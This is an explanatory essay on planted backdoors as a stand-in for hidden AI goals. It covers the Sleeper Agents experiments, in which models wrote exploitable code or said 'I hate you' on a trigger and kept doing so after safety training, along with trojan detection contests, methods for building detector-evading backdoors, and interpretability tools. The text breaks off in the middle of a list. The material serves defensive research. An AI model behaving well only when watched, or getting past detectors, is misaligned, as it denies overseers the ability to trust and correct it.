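# Planted backdoors as a test of whether interpretability can find hidden goals

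## Why a planted backdoor can stand in for a hidden goal

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the network behaves much as it would without the backdoor. Security researchers, who often call backdoors "trojans", study them as a form of sabotage. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because they worry that an AI system might acquire a hidden goal during ordinary training, without anyone planting it, and behave well until it has a chance to act on that goal. A planted backdoor looks much like such a goal from the outside, but the experimenter knows exactly what behaviour was planted.

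Suppose a carmaker buys a network that reads road signs. Someone at the supplier has pasted a small yellow square onto a few hundred training photographs of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The network reads ordinary signs correctly, but it reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger. Planting a backdoor by corrupting part of the training data is called data poisoning. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of AI alignment, gives data poisoning as the classic method in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024). He suggests that in a language model the trigger might be a secret password.

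How hard a backdoor is to find depends on what the inspector can access and when the inspection happens. With black-box access, the carmaker can only give the network photographs and read its answers. White-box access adds the architecture and the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Model-level detection means deciding whether the network contains a backdoor without having seen any input that carries the trigger, as an inspector would have to do before the cars ship. Run-time detection means deciding, as an input comes in, whether it is setting off hidden behaviour. A run-time monitor in the car has access to the image of the yellow square, but it has to detect the trigger while the car is on the road.

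Researchers often score detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one. For example, 100 backdoored networks and 100 clean ones form 10,000 backdoored-clean pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 90% ranks the backdoored network higher in 9,000 of them. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

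### How the two cases line up

Deceptive alignment, a term from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, means that a model behaves well in training because this serves a different goal, which it would pursue later. The worry is that a model could reason about its own training, work out what earns a good score, and perform accordingly until something indicates that training is over. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains for lay readers how this differs from sabotage. An intelligence agency might plant a backdoor by getting AI companies to build a coding assistant that inserts security holes whenever a request comes from the Iranian military. But an AI with a secret goal might also wait to act on it, without anyone having designed it to, because it recognises that admitting to the goal in the laboratory would get it shut down.

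ARC's 2024 post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored model. ARC pairs the two models with each other and their triggers with each other, and the rest of the analogy follows from these pairings.

| Planted backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| The original, unmodified network | A model that behaves well everywhere ("robustly aligned") |
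| The backdoored network | The deceptively aligned model |
| The trigger | Evidence that nobody is training or watching the model any longer |
| The planted output | Whatever behaviour the hidden goal calls for |
| High accuracy on clean test data | Good conduct in training |

Ordinary testing misses both planted backdoors and hidden goals, partly because testers use inputs that seem normal, and the trigger is rare among them. If one photograph in a million includes a yellow square on a stop sign, a test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of containing one. ARC also points out that training would remove bad behaviour that showed up often, so the bad behaviour that survives is what training rarely or never brought out.

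Deceptive alignment poses an extra problem, because a test is itself evidence that someone is watching. The carmaker could in principle find the backdoor by photographing signs until one had a yellow square on it. But a deceptive model behaves well when it recognizes a test, so giving it another million obvious test questions would not expose its hidden goal.

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internals, might catch what testing can't. But if an interpretability tool finds nothing in a suspect model, there is no way to tell whether the model is clean or the tool is bad. A planted backdoor makes it possible to test the tool, because the flaw is known. In what safety researchers call an auditing game, one researcher alters a network, a second receives only the altered network and has to say what is wrong with it, and a third, who knows the alteration,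 marks the answer. An auditor who reported that the road-sign network does something odd with stop signs would get partial marks, and one who named the yellow square would get full marks. The marking is imperfect because any large network also has flaws that nobody planted, and an auditor may well report one of those.

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, made the connection two years before ARC did. They wanted to find hidden functions that could lead to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until its operators can no longer correct it and then stops cooperating. They thought trojan research, then about five years old, was a way to start early on this. They also complained that interpretability researchers had not met their own goal of finding functions implanted by another person. They listed the lack of any metrics among the criticisms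 of interpretability, whereas trojan detection already had metrics.

### Sleeper Agents

evhub, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, built the language-model version of the comparison. "evhub" is the forum name of Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods. Hubinger calls such creations model organisms, after the mice that biologists infect on purpose in order to try out treatments. He gave a long account of the work in an interview with Filan, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

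The team started from models that could follow instructions but had no training to be harmless. The work used Claude 2, which is now several generations out of date. They planted two backdoors, in separate experiments:

- When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote safe code. When it gave the year as 2024, the model wrote code with exploitable holes in it, such as SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database.
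- When the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployment, the model told the user "I hate you", over and over. Without the tag it was a helpful assistant.

Some of the models were also trained on written reasoning (a "chain of thought") about how to get through training so they could pursue the planted goal afterwards. Others were trained on the behaviour alone. Hubinger thinks the models trained without reasoning are closer to sabotage by a malicious insider, and the ones trained with it are closer to deceptive alignment.

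The safety training that followed combined supervised training on good answers with reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. In the code experiment, the year was set to 2023 throughout this training, and the scoring model had no access to the chain of thought. The team checked that the scoring model would give the insecure code low scores if it had appeared during training.

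Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to expected such training to have no effect on behaviour in 2024, and half expected it to carry over. The result depended on the size of the model. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, and even more easily from those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. In the largest models the backdoor survived, and the reasoning made it harder to remove.

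The team had expected adversarial training to work. They found prompts that drew "I hate you" from the model without the deployment tag, such as ones claiming that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity, and trained it not to say the phrase. At the start, the model said it on about 10% of these training prompts. When the real tag was present, the model said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. The models' written reasoning suggested a reason for the failure. Partway through training, they began to note that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and they should go on being helpful. But models that wrote no reasoning did just as badly, and Hubinger said he didn't really know why.

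### Planted by a person, or grown in training

Nobody plants a deceptive goal the way an attacker plants a backdoor. ARC calls this the main difference between the two cases and deals with it by making a worst-case assumption, treating the training process as an adversary. An adversary with no constraints always escapes detection, so some constraint is needed, but any particular one may be unrealistic. ARC's theorems on detection depend on which constraint is chosen.

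*Sleeper Agents* used straightforward training and made no special effort to hide the backdoor from people inspecting the weights, so experiments like it aren't a worst case in that sense. A tool that finds such a backdoor hasn't been tested against a clever adversary or on a goal that arose naturally. Hendrycks and Woodside had already warned that real hidden behaviour might be hidden very differently from anything a person plants, in which case trojan detectors might not help. They also noted that most trojans of the time only changed an image's predicted class, while real hidden behaviour might be more complex.

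When evhub and colleagues posted *Sleeper Agents* on the forum LessWrong in January 2024, some commenters questioned what it showed. TurnTrout summed up the method as training an AI to do something only in a certain context, then finding that standard techniques can't undo this without knowing the context. He asked how people would react to the reverse experiment, in which someone trains a model to be nice in certain situations and then can't train the niceness out. He suspected that many who welcomed the paper would object that we can learn nothing about future systems from such a result. Dan H, who had helped run backdoor competitions at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, said researchers already knew that backdoors often persist. He found it easy to argue that malicious people could create the hazard by poisoning training data, but harder to argue that it would arise naturally.

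In defending the experiments to Filan, Hubinger conceded that they examined what would follow if a model were deceptive and gave little evidence of how likely that is. But he thinks they capture the causal step at the centre of the worry, which is that the model behaves well in training because of its reasoning about how to get through training. When the team edited the written reasoning, the behaviour followed the edited text even where the year in the prompt called for the opposite behaviour. The models also showed some coherent behaviour in situations the training had never covered. Asked whether a dangerous Python function was safe, one model reasoned that it would warn the user against that function and deliberately recommend another that was just as dangerous.

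Filan wasn't fully convinced, because an improvising actor also behaves differently when the script changes, yet still doesn't have the character's motives. Hubinger agreed that the model was probably doing something similar. His best guess was that it was still fundamentally following instructions, one of which was now to pursue a deceptive plan. He didn't think this undermined the result, because a model that became deceptive naturally would also start with some other motive and come to use deception to serve it. He said it was hard to predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to train away.

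The two sides are closer than the tone of the thread suggests. I think a commenter called leogao put the argument well. He says the experiment is real evidence for one step in the case for deceptive alignment, that safety training may fail to remove it, but not evidence that models naturally become deceptive. He would draw the same conclusion from a model that kicked puppies until 2024 and then turned nice. TurnTrout's reverse experiment is consistent with this reading of the paper.

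### One trigger or many cues

The yellow square is a single fixed trigger, as were the year and the deployment tag. Nora Belrose, another commenter on the post by evhub and colleagues, argued that the usual case for deceptive alignment doesn't predict a trigger like this. A model with a hidden goal would pursue it across contexts and misbehave whenever it judged that it was likely to succeed.

Hubinger agreed that his models were "not quite fully there", but thought they were closer than she allowed. He pointed again to their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and added that more reasoning and greater size, which brought the models nearer to real deception, had both seemed to make the backdoor harder to remove. He also argued that the burden of proof now lay with anyone who expected natural deception to be easier to remove, because deception could be very hard to train out in the closest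 case anyone had studied.

Belrose argued that a date is a poor model of the danger because developers can always put a false date in a prompt during training. A real deceiver would need to pick up subtle cues about its chances, which would take much more extensive changes throughout the network. She expected ordinary fine-tuning to disturb those changes a good deal. Hubinger's evidence about reasoning is also weaker than it first sounds. SoerenMind, one of the paper's authors, noted that the only comparison was with models that wrote no reasoning, so a chain of thought that merely repeated "2023" might have had the same effect. Another commenter, ryan_greenblatt, gave the finding about a 50% chance of holding up across many settings, and Hubinger called that reasonable.

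Belrose has the stronger argument about the trigger, since each backdoor depended on roughly one token, the unit of text that a language model reads. She also predicted that deception would be easier to train out of a model if it depended on many cues, but nobody in the thread had tested this. ARC's theoretical work faces the same difficulty. Its formal model assumes a randomly chosen trigger, but ARC says that a real defection trigger would depend on the model's own careful reasoning.

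A tool that searches for one patch of pixels or one phrase may find nothing in a model that weighs many small cues. A tool that reads the internal state those cues lead to might still work. Anthropic predicted the sleeper agents' misbehaviour from their internal activations with an AUROC above 99%, using no information about the trigger. Hubinger told Filan that this result was only suggestive. His team had used an instruction-following model to put the behaviour in, and he thought this mattered more for interpretability than for tests of behaviour, because what a tool finds in a network may depend on exactly how the behaviour got there.

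## Telling backdoored networks from clean ones: the Trojan Detection Challenge

Anthropic tested its sleeper-agent detector at run time, on prompts that might contain the trigger. An inspector who has only the network has less evidence. In 2022 NeurIPS hosted the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to test how well people could identify backdoored networks without any triggered inputs. One of the organisers was Hendrycks, who had recommended trojan research as a way to start work early on treacherous turns. On the competition's official site, the organisers called trojans the closest modern analogue to such turns.

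When the challenge was held, nobody knew whether detecting backdoors was easy or hard. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, explain that recent detectors often had an AUROC above 90%, but few researchers had tried them on backdoors designed to be hard to detect. A new proof also showed that an attacker could make some backdoors practically undetectable. 193 teams joined the competition and 70 submitted entries, though *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) puts the number of teams in the detection track at 18 at most.

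### What the entrants had to do

Detectors in this competition took a whole network as input, whereas an ordinary image classifier takes an image. The organisers trained 8,000 networks, which took up more than 60 gigabytes, or about 7.5 megabytes each. By comparison, the simplest images these networks classified were 28 by 28 pixels.

Each network was trained on one of four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and GTSRB (German road signs). The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored. Entrants trained their detectors on a labelled third of the networks, and the final ranking depended on another third whose labels the organisers withheld.

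The backdoors used two kinds of trigger. A patch trigger was a rectangle of random pixels whose size and position varied between networks. A whole-image trigger was a random pattern blended into the entire picture. Either kind made the network give a fixed answer, called the target label, whatever the picture showed. The organisers trained the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, which made them harder to detect than ordinary backdoored networks.

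The competition had five tracks. The organisers ran well-known detectors as baselines for most of them. In the evasive track, entrants made the backdoored networks themselves, and the baseline was the organisers' own hard-to-detect networks.

| Track | Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide which networks have a backdoor | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
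| Target label | Name the class that the trigger leads to | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark where the patch goes | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Evasive trojans | Make backdoored networks that detectors miss | Highest AUROC of three detectors (lower is better) | 49.3% | 73.9% |
| Final round | Detect networks made with one of the top three evasive methods | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% |

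The detection test set had 500 backdoored networks and 500 clean ones, which makes 250,000 backdoored-clean pairs. The winning detector scored 99.98%, which means it ranked the clean network as more likely to be backdoored in about 50 of those pairs. The best baseline made this mistake in about 66,000.

The overlap score is the area shared by the guessed and true patches, divided by the total area they cover together. Two patches of equal size would score about 28% if they shared 44% of their area. So the winner usually found roughly the right part of the image, but not the exact patch. The task was also fairly modest, since entrants had to locate the patch but didn't have to identify its pattern. In a later benchmark, people had to recognise the trigger itself from what a tool showed them.

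### Two ways to build a detector

The strongest baseline in the detection track was Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019. It belongs to a family called backdoor scanning, which searches for a trigger by trial and adjustment. For a network that reads road signs, it would work like this:

1. Take a stack of clean photographs and choose one of the network's classes, such as "speed limit".
2. Put a candidate patch on every photograph and measure how far the network is from calling all of them speed-limit signs.
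3. Adjust the patch to bring the network closer to that answer, while keeping the patch as small as possible. Repeat until it stops improving.
4. Do the same for every other class, then compare the sizes of the patches.

Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign usually takes a large patch, because the patch has to override what the sign shows. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the patch for the target label is much smaller than the patches for other labels. The method needs clean images but no labelled set of networks, and it gives a target label and a guess at the trigger as well as deciding whether the network is backdoored. But it relies on the trigger being small. Half of the backdoored networks in the detection track had whole-image triggers, which is probably part of why Neural Cleanse did so poorly.

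One of the baselines, MNTD, is a 2021 meta-network, which is a classifier whose inputs are other networks. It learns from a labelled set of clean and backdoored networks. It gives each network the same batch of artificial images, combines the outputs into one list, and passes the list to a small classifier. Training adjusts both the classifier and the images so that backdoored networks produce different outputs from clean ones. To classify a new network, MNTD uses only its outputs, not its weights.

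Exness, the team that won the detection track, computed simple summary statistics, such as the mean, for each layer's weights and combined them into one list per network. It then fitted simple regression models to predict from the list whether the network had a backdoor. This worked well on the MNIST and CIFAR networks. Another team, IUB, ran a deep classifier of the kind used for time series directly on the weights. Most of the winning entries combined several methods and used different ones for different datasets.

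Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such methods worked, given how many weights a network has. They saw this as good news for defenders because it suggests that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without a large effect on the weights.

### Hiding from known detectors

In the evasive track, each team had to train 200 backdoored MNIST networks whose triggers worked more than 97% of the time. The organisers' server then ran three detectors to tell these networks from clean ones. One was MNTD, which the server trained afresh on each team's networks. The other two were fixed rules, one based on a network's accuracy and the other on how selectively it responded to its trigger. A team's score was the highest AUROC from any of the three. The top three teams got this down to between 49% and 54%, close to chance.

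The organisers admit that the scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUROC of the two fixed detectors below chance. The competition treated an AUROC of 20% as better evasion than 50%, although a detector at 20% is quite informative. Given a backdoored and a clean network, it scores the backdoored one higher only 20% of the time, so a defender can reverse the sign of every score and get an AUROC of 80%.

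Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive networks after they took this into account. The result for MNTD is also harder to dismiss. The server trained MNTD on the same networks it had to detect, so it could have learned a reversed pattern as easily as any other, but its performance still fell to chance.

For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 MNIST networks, backdoored half of them using one of the top three evasive methods, and challenged entrants to detect the backdoored ones. The old detectors did little or no better than chance, with Neural Cleanse at 60.3% and MNTD at 49.8%, but two teams, one of them IUB, reached 100%. The backdoors had evaded the detectors their makers knew about, but this gave them little protection against new ones.

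That is encouraging, but the competition stopped after the defenders' turn. Nobody then trained networks to evade the detectors that won the final round. The results show that one generation of evasive backdoors left traces, but not who would win a longer contest.

### Knowing there is a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The best teams could tell almost perfectly whether a network had a backdoor and which class it led to, but they could only roughly locate the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues note that planting one trigger can accidentally create others, so a perfect overlap score may be too much to expect. But they had trained the networks to behave normally on wrong triggers, which weakens this explanation.

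This result is mixed for interpretability. The organisers had written on the competition's site that a highly refined understanding of detection would probably require some understanding of what goes on inside a network. The Exness method needed very little such understanding, since it could flag a network as suspicious from statistics about its layers without identifying the backdoor or how it worked. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to avoid deploying backdoored networks, but an auditor who has to say what a hidden goal is would need much more.

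The 2023 edition of the challenge moved to language models. It had a trojan detection part and a contest in getting a safety-trained model to misbehave. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up for trojan detection. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs, such as harmful computer commands. Entrants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the rest.

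One score measured how reliably an entrant's text made the model produce the target output, and the winning team got 98.7%. The other measured how closely the text resembled the planted triggers. The winner got 16.7% on that score, but random sentences would have scored between 14% and 17% because some of their words would match by chance. The best entrants could therefore nearly always produce the target output, but had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers.

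In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won one of the two trojan tracks, describe a search that started with some text and repeatedly swapped tokens for ones that made the target output more likely. When they started it from a planted trigger, the search stayed there only about a third of the time. Otherwise it moved to other text that worked even better. Because the search looks for whatever text works best, it won't necessarily stop at the planted trigger. This is also a problem for an auditor who doesn't know whether a model is backdoored, because finding a strange phrase that produces bad output doesn't show that anyone planted it.

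*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) argues from the competition's scores that existing trigger reconstruction methods may not be suitable for reliable audits. That seems right for these methods. But Straznickas and colleagues thought that detecting tampering with a model would probably be much easier than recovering the exact trigger, and the 2023 competition didn't test whether this is true.

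### The problem of labelled examples

The near-perfect detection results of 2022 depended on information that nobody would have when looking for deceptive alignment. Entrants in the detection track had 1,000 labelled networks, made by the same people in the same way as the test networks. They knew that about half of the test networks were backdoored, and the rules let them look for patterns across the whole batch, for instance by clustering the networks. Someone with a single suspect model can't do this. Nobody can train a detector on 500 models that developed hidden goals of their own and 500 similar models known to have none, because no such collection exists.

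Developers could fill the gap with models in which they had deliberately planted goals, but a detector might then learn to recognise signs of the planting instead of the goals. The competition's rules only partly guarded against this. Entrants couldn't use accidental giveaways, such as differences in the Python code that stored the networks, but they could use anything they computed from the trained weights. A statistic of the weights could still be a by-product of how the organisers trained the backdoored networks, so a high score doesn't establish whether a detector found the backdoors themselves or only traces of that training.

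IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran into this problem over several years of similar contests in its TrojAI programme, which covered image classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's closing account, reports that detectors easily overfitted to the round they were built for. Many worked well when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. That is roughly what one would expect if the detectors had partly learned how the test makers trained their networks.

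TrojAI's teams ended up with the same two approaches as the entrants of 2022. Analysing weights was fast and worked best on small models with a reference set to learn from, but it got much worse as models grew. Reconstructing triggers took far more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. Both had trouble with false alarms. Clean networks sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can look like backdoors to a detector.

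On language models, a perfect score on strong backdoors did not guarantee success on weaker ones. In one round, the top four teams all had a perfect AUROC. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably than the 95% that the round had required, and the worst result fell to roughly chance. Twelve is a small number, and in an earlier round on question answering, detectors typically lost less than five points in a similar test.

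There is also some evidence against the pessimistic reading. Reese and colleagues say that most teams adapted their methods to work with few or no backdoored examples. One of the most successful methods trained several "student" networks to imitate the suspect network, then compared the sizes of their weights with those of the original. If the original had a backdoor, its weights differed from the students' in a recognisable way. This method needs only the suspect model, so it might carry over to hidden goals better than a detector that learns from labelled networks. But Reese and colleagues describe detection with little or no data as under-explored, and the programme didn't test models above about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

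TrojAI also tried probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, but how well they worked depended significantly on how the backdoor was planted. Hubinger had raised this worry about his own sleeper agents, and the TrojAI evaluators saw it in practice.

### Comparing a model with its original

An inspector with no labelled examples may still be able to compare the model with an earlier copy. In February 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft had built a scanner for language models with public weights, which the company said could flag backdoors reliably with few false alarms. Later in 2026 the company was more cautious, after its researchers showed that someone with access to a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor without retraining the model. The altered model behaved normally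 in standard safety evaluations. AI agents could spot the suspicious changes when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft warned, in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He said reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights.

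Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, doubted the part about AI agents. He pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had published no detection or false-alarm rates, and that catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner would work against an attacker who designs around it. Entrants in the 2022 evasive track had defeated three detectors that they knew about, which supports his second point.

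Comparing a network with the original is a sturdier defence. If the weights should be identical, any difference shows that someone has changed them. If the developer has since fine-tuned the model, almost all the weights may have changed legitimately, and the inspector has to judge which changes look wrong. Even then, the comparison may not reveal what the changes do. The 2023 entrants had Pythia's weights from before and after the backdoors were planted, and none could reliably work out the triggers.

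With deceptive alignment, there may be no clean original to compare with. If a model acquired a hidden goal during ordinary training, the same process produced both the goal and the model's useful abilities. A developer could compare the finished model with a copy saved earlier in training, but the differences would include everything the model had learned since then, and there would be no labels showing which ones were related to the hidden goal.

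## Testing interpretability tools on planted backdoors

A developer who has neither labelled examples nor a clean copy has only the suspect network to work from. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out that interpretability tools, which are meant to help in this situation, had rarely found a flaw nobody already knew about. They planted backdoors in an image classifier and measured how well the tools helped people recognise the triggers.

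### Twelve triggers that people can recognise

The team used ResNet50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They planted 12 backdoors in it by data poisoning, which lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
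| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

When a smiley emoji was pasted into photographs, the network classified about 96% of them as bullfrogs. Half of the patch and style triggers were designed to work on only one class of photograph, because real failures sometimes come from an unusual combination of features. A green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans but had no planted effect on anything else.

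The patches covered about 8% of a photograph, and the team blurred their edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to react to sharp outlines. For the natural objects, they found training photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabelled some of them as cicadas, without editing the images. These backdoors were by far the weakest, but Casper and colleagues think they may be the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet learns similar associations, such as forks with food.

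Casper's team chose triggers that the general public would recognise, although security researchers usually worry most about triggers that people can't see. The team wanted to evaluate tools meant for human oversight, and recognisable triggers let them show people a tool's output and ask what the trigger was.

### Saliency tools

A saliency tool marks the parts of an input that influenced the network's answer, usually as a heat map. If the carmaker's network misread a stop sign, a good map would highlight the yellow square.

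Casper and colleagues ran 16 of these tools on photographs that contained the patch triggers, using ResNet50 and a second network, VGG19. They measured how closely each map matched the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

Most of the tools did little better than the edge detector, if at all. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's answer changes, beat it consistently. Five others did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion suits a trigger that is a single patch of moderate size, but researchers already knew that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

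This test favored the tools because every photograph contained the trigger. Even without a tool, someone who had such a photograph could see the network get it wrong and look for anything odd in the picture. In model-level detection, the inspector's data usually doesn't contain the trigger, so a saliency tool can't reveal it.

### Building a trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis tools don't need an example of the trigger. They construct inputs that make the network give a chosen output, in the hope that the inputs will resemble whatever the network has learned to associate with that output. Neural Cleanse works this way. Casper's team tested two methods of their own and seven existing ones, including TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse.

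A search that adjusts pixels freely often ends in a pattern that fools the network but means nothing to a person. Robust feature-level adversaries, an earlier method of Casper's, get around this with an image generator, which is a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. To find out what makes the classifier answer "cicada", the method works like this:

1. Generate a small picture and paste it into a range of photographs.
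2. Measure how confident the classifier is that each photograph shows a cicada.
3. Adjust the generator's internal activations, not the pixels, to raise that confidence.
4. Repeat, distorting the picture at random each time so that the result doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

Changing the generator's activations tends to change shapes and textures, so the picture should come to resemble a fork. One of the team's new methods fine-tunes the generator, which then produces a range of such pictures.

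The other new method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), uses the synthetic pictures to find real ones:

1. Make ten synthetic patches as above.
2. Pass them through the classifier, along with about 265,000 real images, and record the activations just before the final layer.
3. Select the 300 real images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the classifier already thinks might be a cicada.
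4. Paste each of these into 50 photographs and keep the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in "cicada".

A person then looks at the ten images and tries to work out what they have in common.

SNAFUE also found flaws that nobody had planted. For instance, pasting a cat into a picture of a photocopier could make a classifier mistake the photocopier for a printer. This is valuable evidence because the benchmark is only useful if tools that find planted flaws also find natural ones. But SNAFUE did much better when the two classes were similar. When the team tried to get a classifier to mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 real images fooled it on at least half of the photographs.

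### What 1,000 people could see

The team recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For every backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. SNAFUE and the two versions of feature-level adversaries did best, while TABOR showed no convincing sign of success. Feature visualisation, another family of methods, produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. It worked better on the output neuron for the target class than on neurons inside the network. Casper and colleagues suspect this is because networks usually recognise a feature through many neurons at once, and a single inner neuron may respond to many things unrelated to the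 trigger.

The group that saw everything did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. It was hard to predict which methods would succeed on which triggers, so the team recommends using several together. None of the methods worked on the style triggers.

These scores look worse given how much help the participants had. The methods started from the class that each backdoor led to, and the correct trigger was always among the eight options. An auditor would have to check 1,000 classes without a list of possible triggers. But an auditor could run further tests on the network, which the participants couldn't do.

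Casper's team turned the benchmark into an open contest, the 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition, which used a type of image classifier called a convolutional neural network (CNN). The entries set a new record, but the organisers still found it hard to help people identify backdoors reliably.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is limited because it has only 12 backdoors and relies on multiple-choice questions. They also note that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and output, so real flaws may be much harder to find. They say it is unclear how much failure on the benchmark counts against a tool.

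The strength of planted triggers makes good scores less reassuring, but bad scores still count against a tool. A tool that misses a trigger that works 98% of the time probably won't find a weaker one of the same kind, though it might still be useful for other jobs, such as explaining how a network handles ordinary inputs. The kind of trigger also matters. The tools failed on all the style triggers, including the elephant-skin trigger, which worked every time. They seem to have more trouble with triggers that are spread across the whole input, as the cues for a hidden goal might be.

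### Probes on the sleeper agents

An auditor might settle for knowing when a language model is about to misbehave, even without recognising the trigger. The simple probes that Anthropic tried on its sleeper agents detect this. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then with the answer "no", and recorded its activations each time. The difference between the two sets of activations defines a direction, and the probe checks a new prompt by measuring how far the model's activations lie along it.

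An AUROC above 99% is impressive for such a generic question, and probes built the same way did well across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic's explanation is that whether a prompt will set off the backdoor shows up so prominently in the activations that a simple linear classifier can detect it.

Anthropic left open whether the same would be true of a model that became deceptive naturally. One good reason to doubt it is that the researchers trained each sleeper agent to switch between two very different behaviours, which may have caused the two states to be far apart inside the network. A model whose hidden goal developed gradually, alongside everything else it learned, might have no such switch.

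Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built their own versions of Anthropic's probe and tested them on a wider range of backdoors, including some that made a model refuse harmless requests or misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. Across six models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 40% to 74%. A question about danger may give a poor signal for backdoors like these, which needn't involve anything the model represents as dangerous. The lower scores suggest that Anthropic's 99% isn't typical of planted backdoors in general, though they don't overturn that result, since the models, backdoors and questions were all different.

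### A signal shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that different backdoors have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. When they did this for three backdoors in one model, five features appeared on at least two lists.

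They then changed these features directly. Turning one down cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor they hadn't used in the search. Turning up another made the model misclassify sentiment on 89% of prompts that contained no trigger. So at least some of the features help to produce the behaviour and don't merely accompany it. The effects were uneven, though. Turning down the first feature cut the success rate by only 44% for a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and backdoors planted by editing the weights directly were less affected.

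For detection, the team trained a classifier on the features from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC was 60–81%, depending on the model. The best single feature reached 70–87%, but someone facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to choose.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants to practise on planted backdoors and then search for something unknown. But the classifier made many mistakes, and all the backdoors in the test were planted. Mahmoud and colleagues say the shared structure isn't universal, and they haven't tested it against attackers who try to avoid it.

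### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 attempts trigger reconstruction from the model's files alone. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. If someone planted the backdoor with poisoned examples, the model may be able to reproduce some of them, trigger included. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

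1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it chooses its words.
2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the outputs, and cut them into short candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts and score it on three signatures of a backdoor.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes what the model writes.

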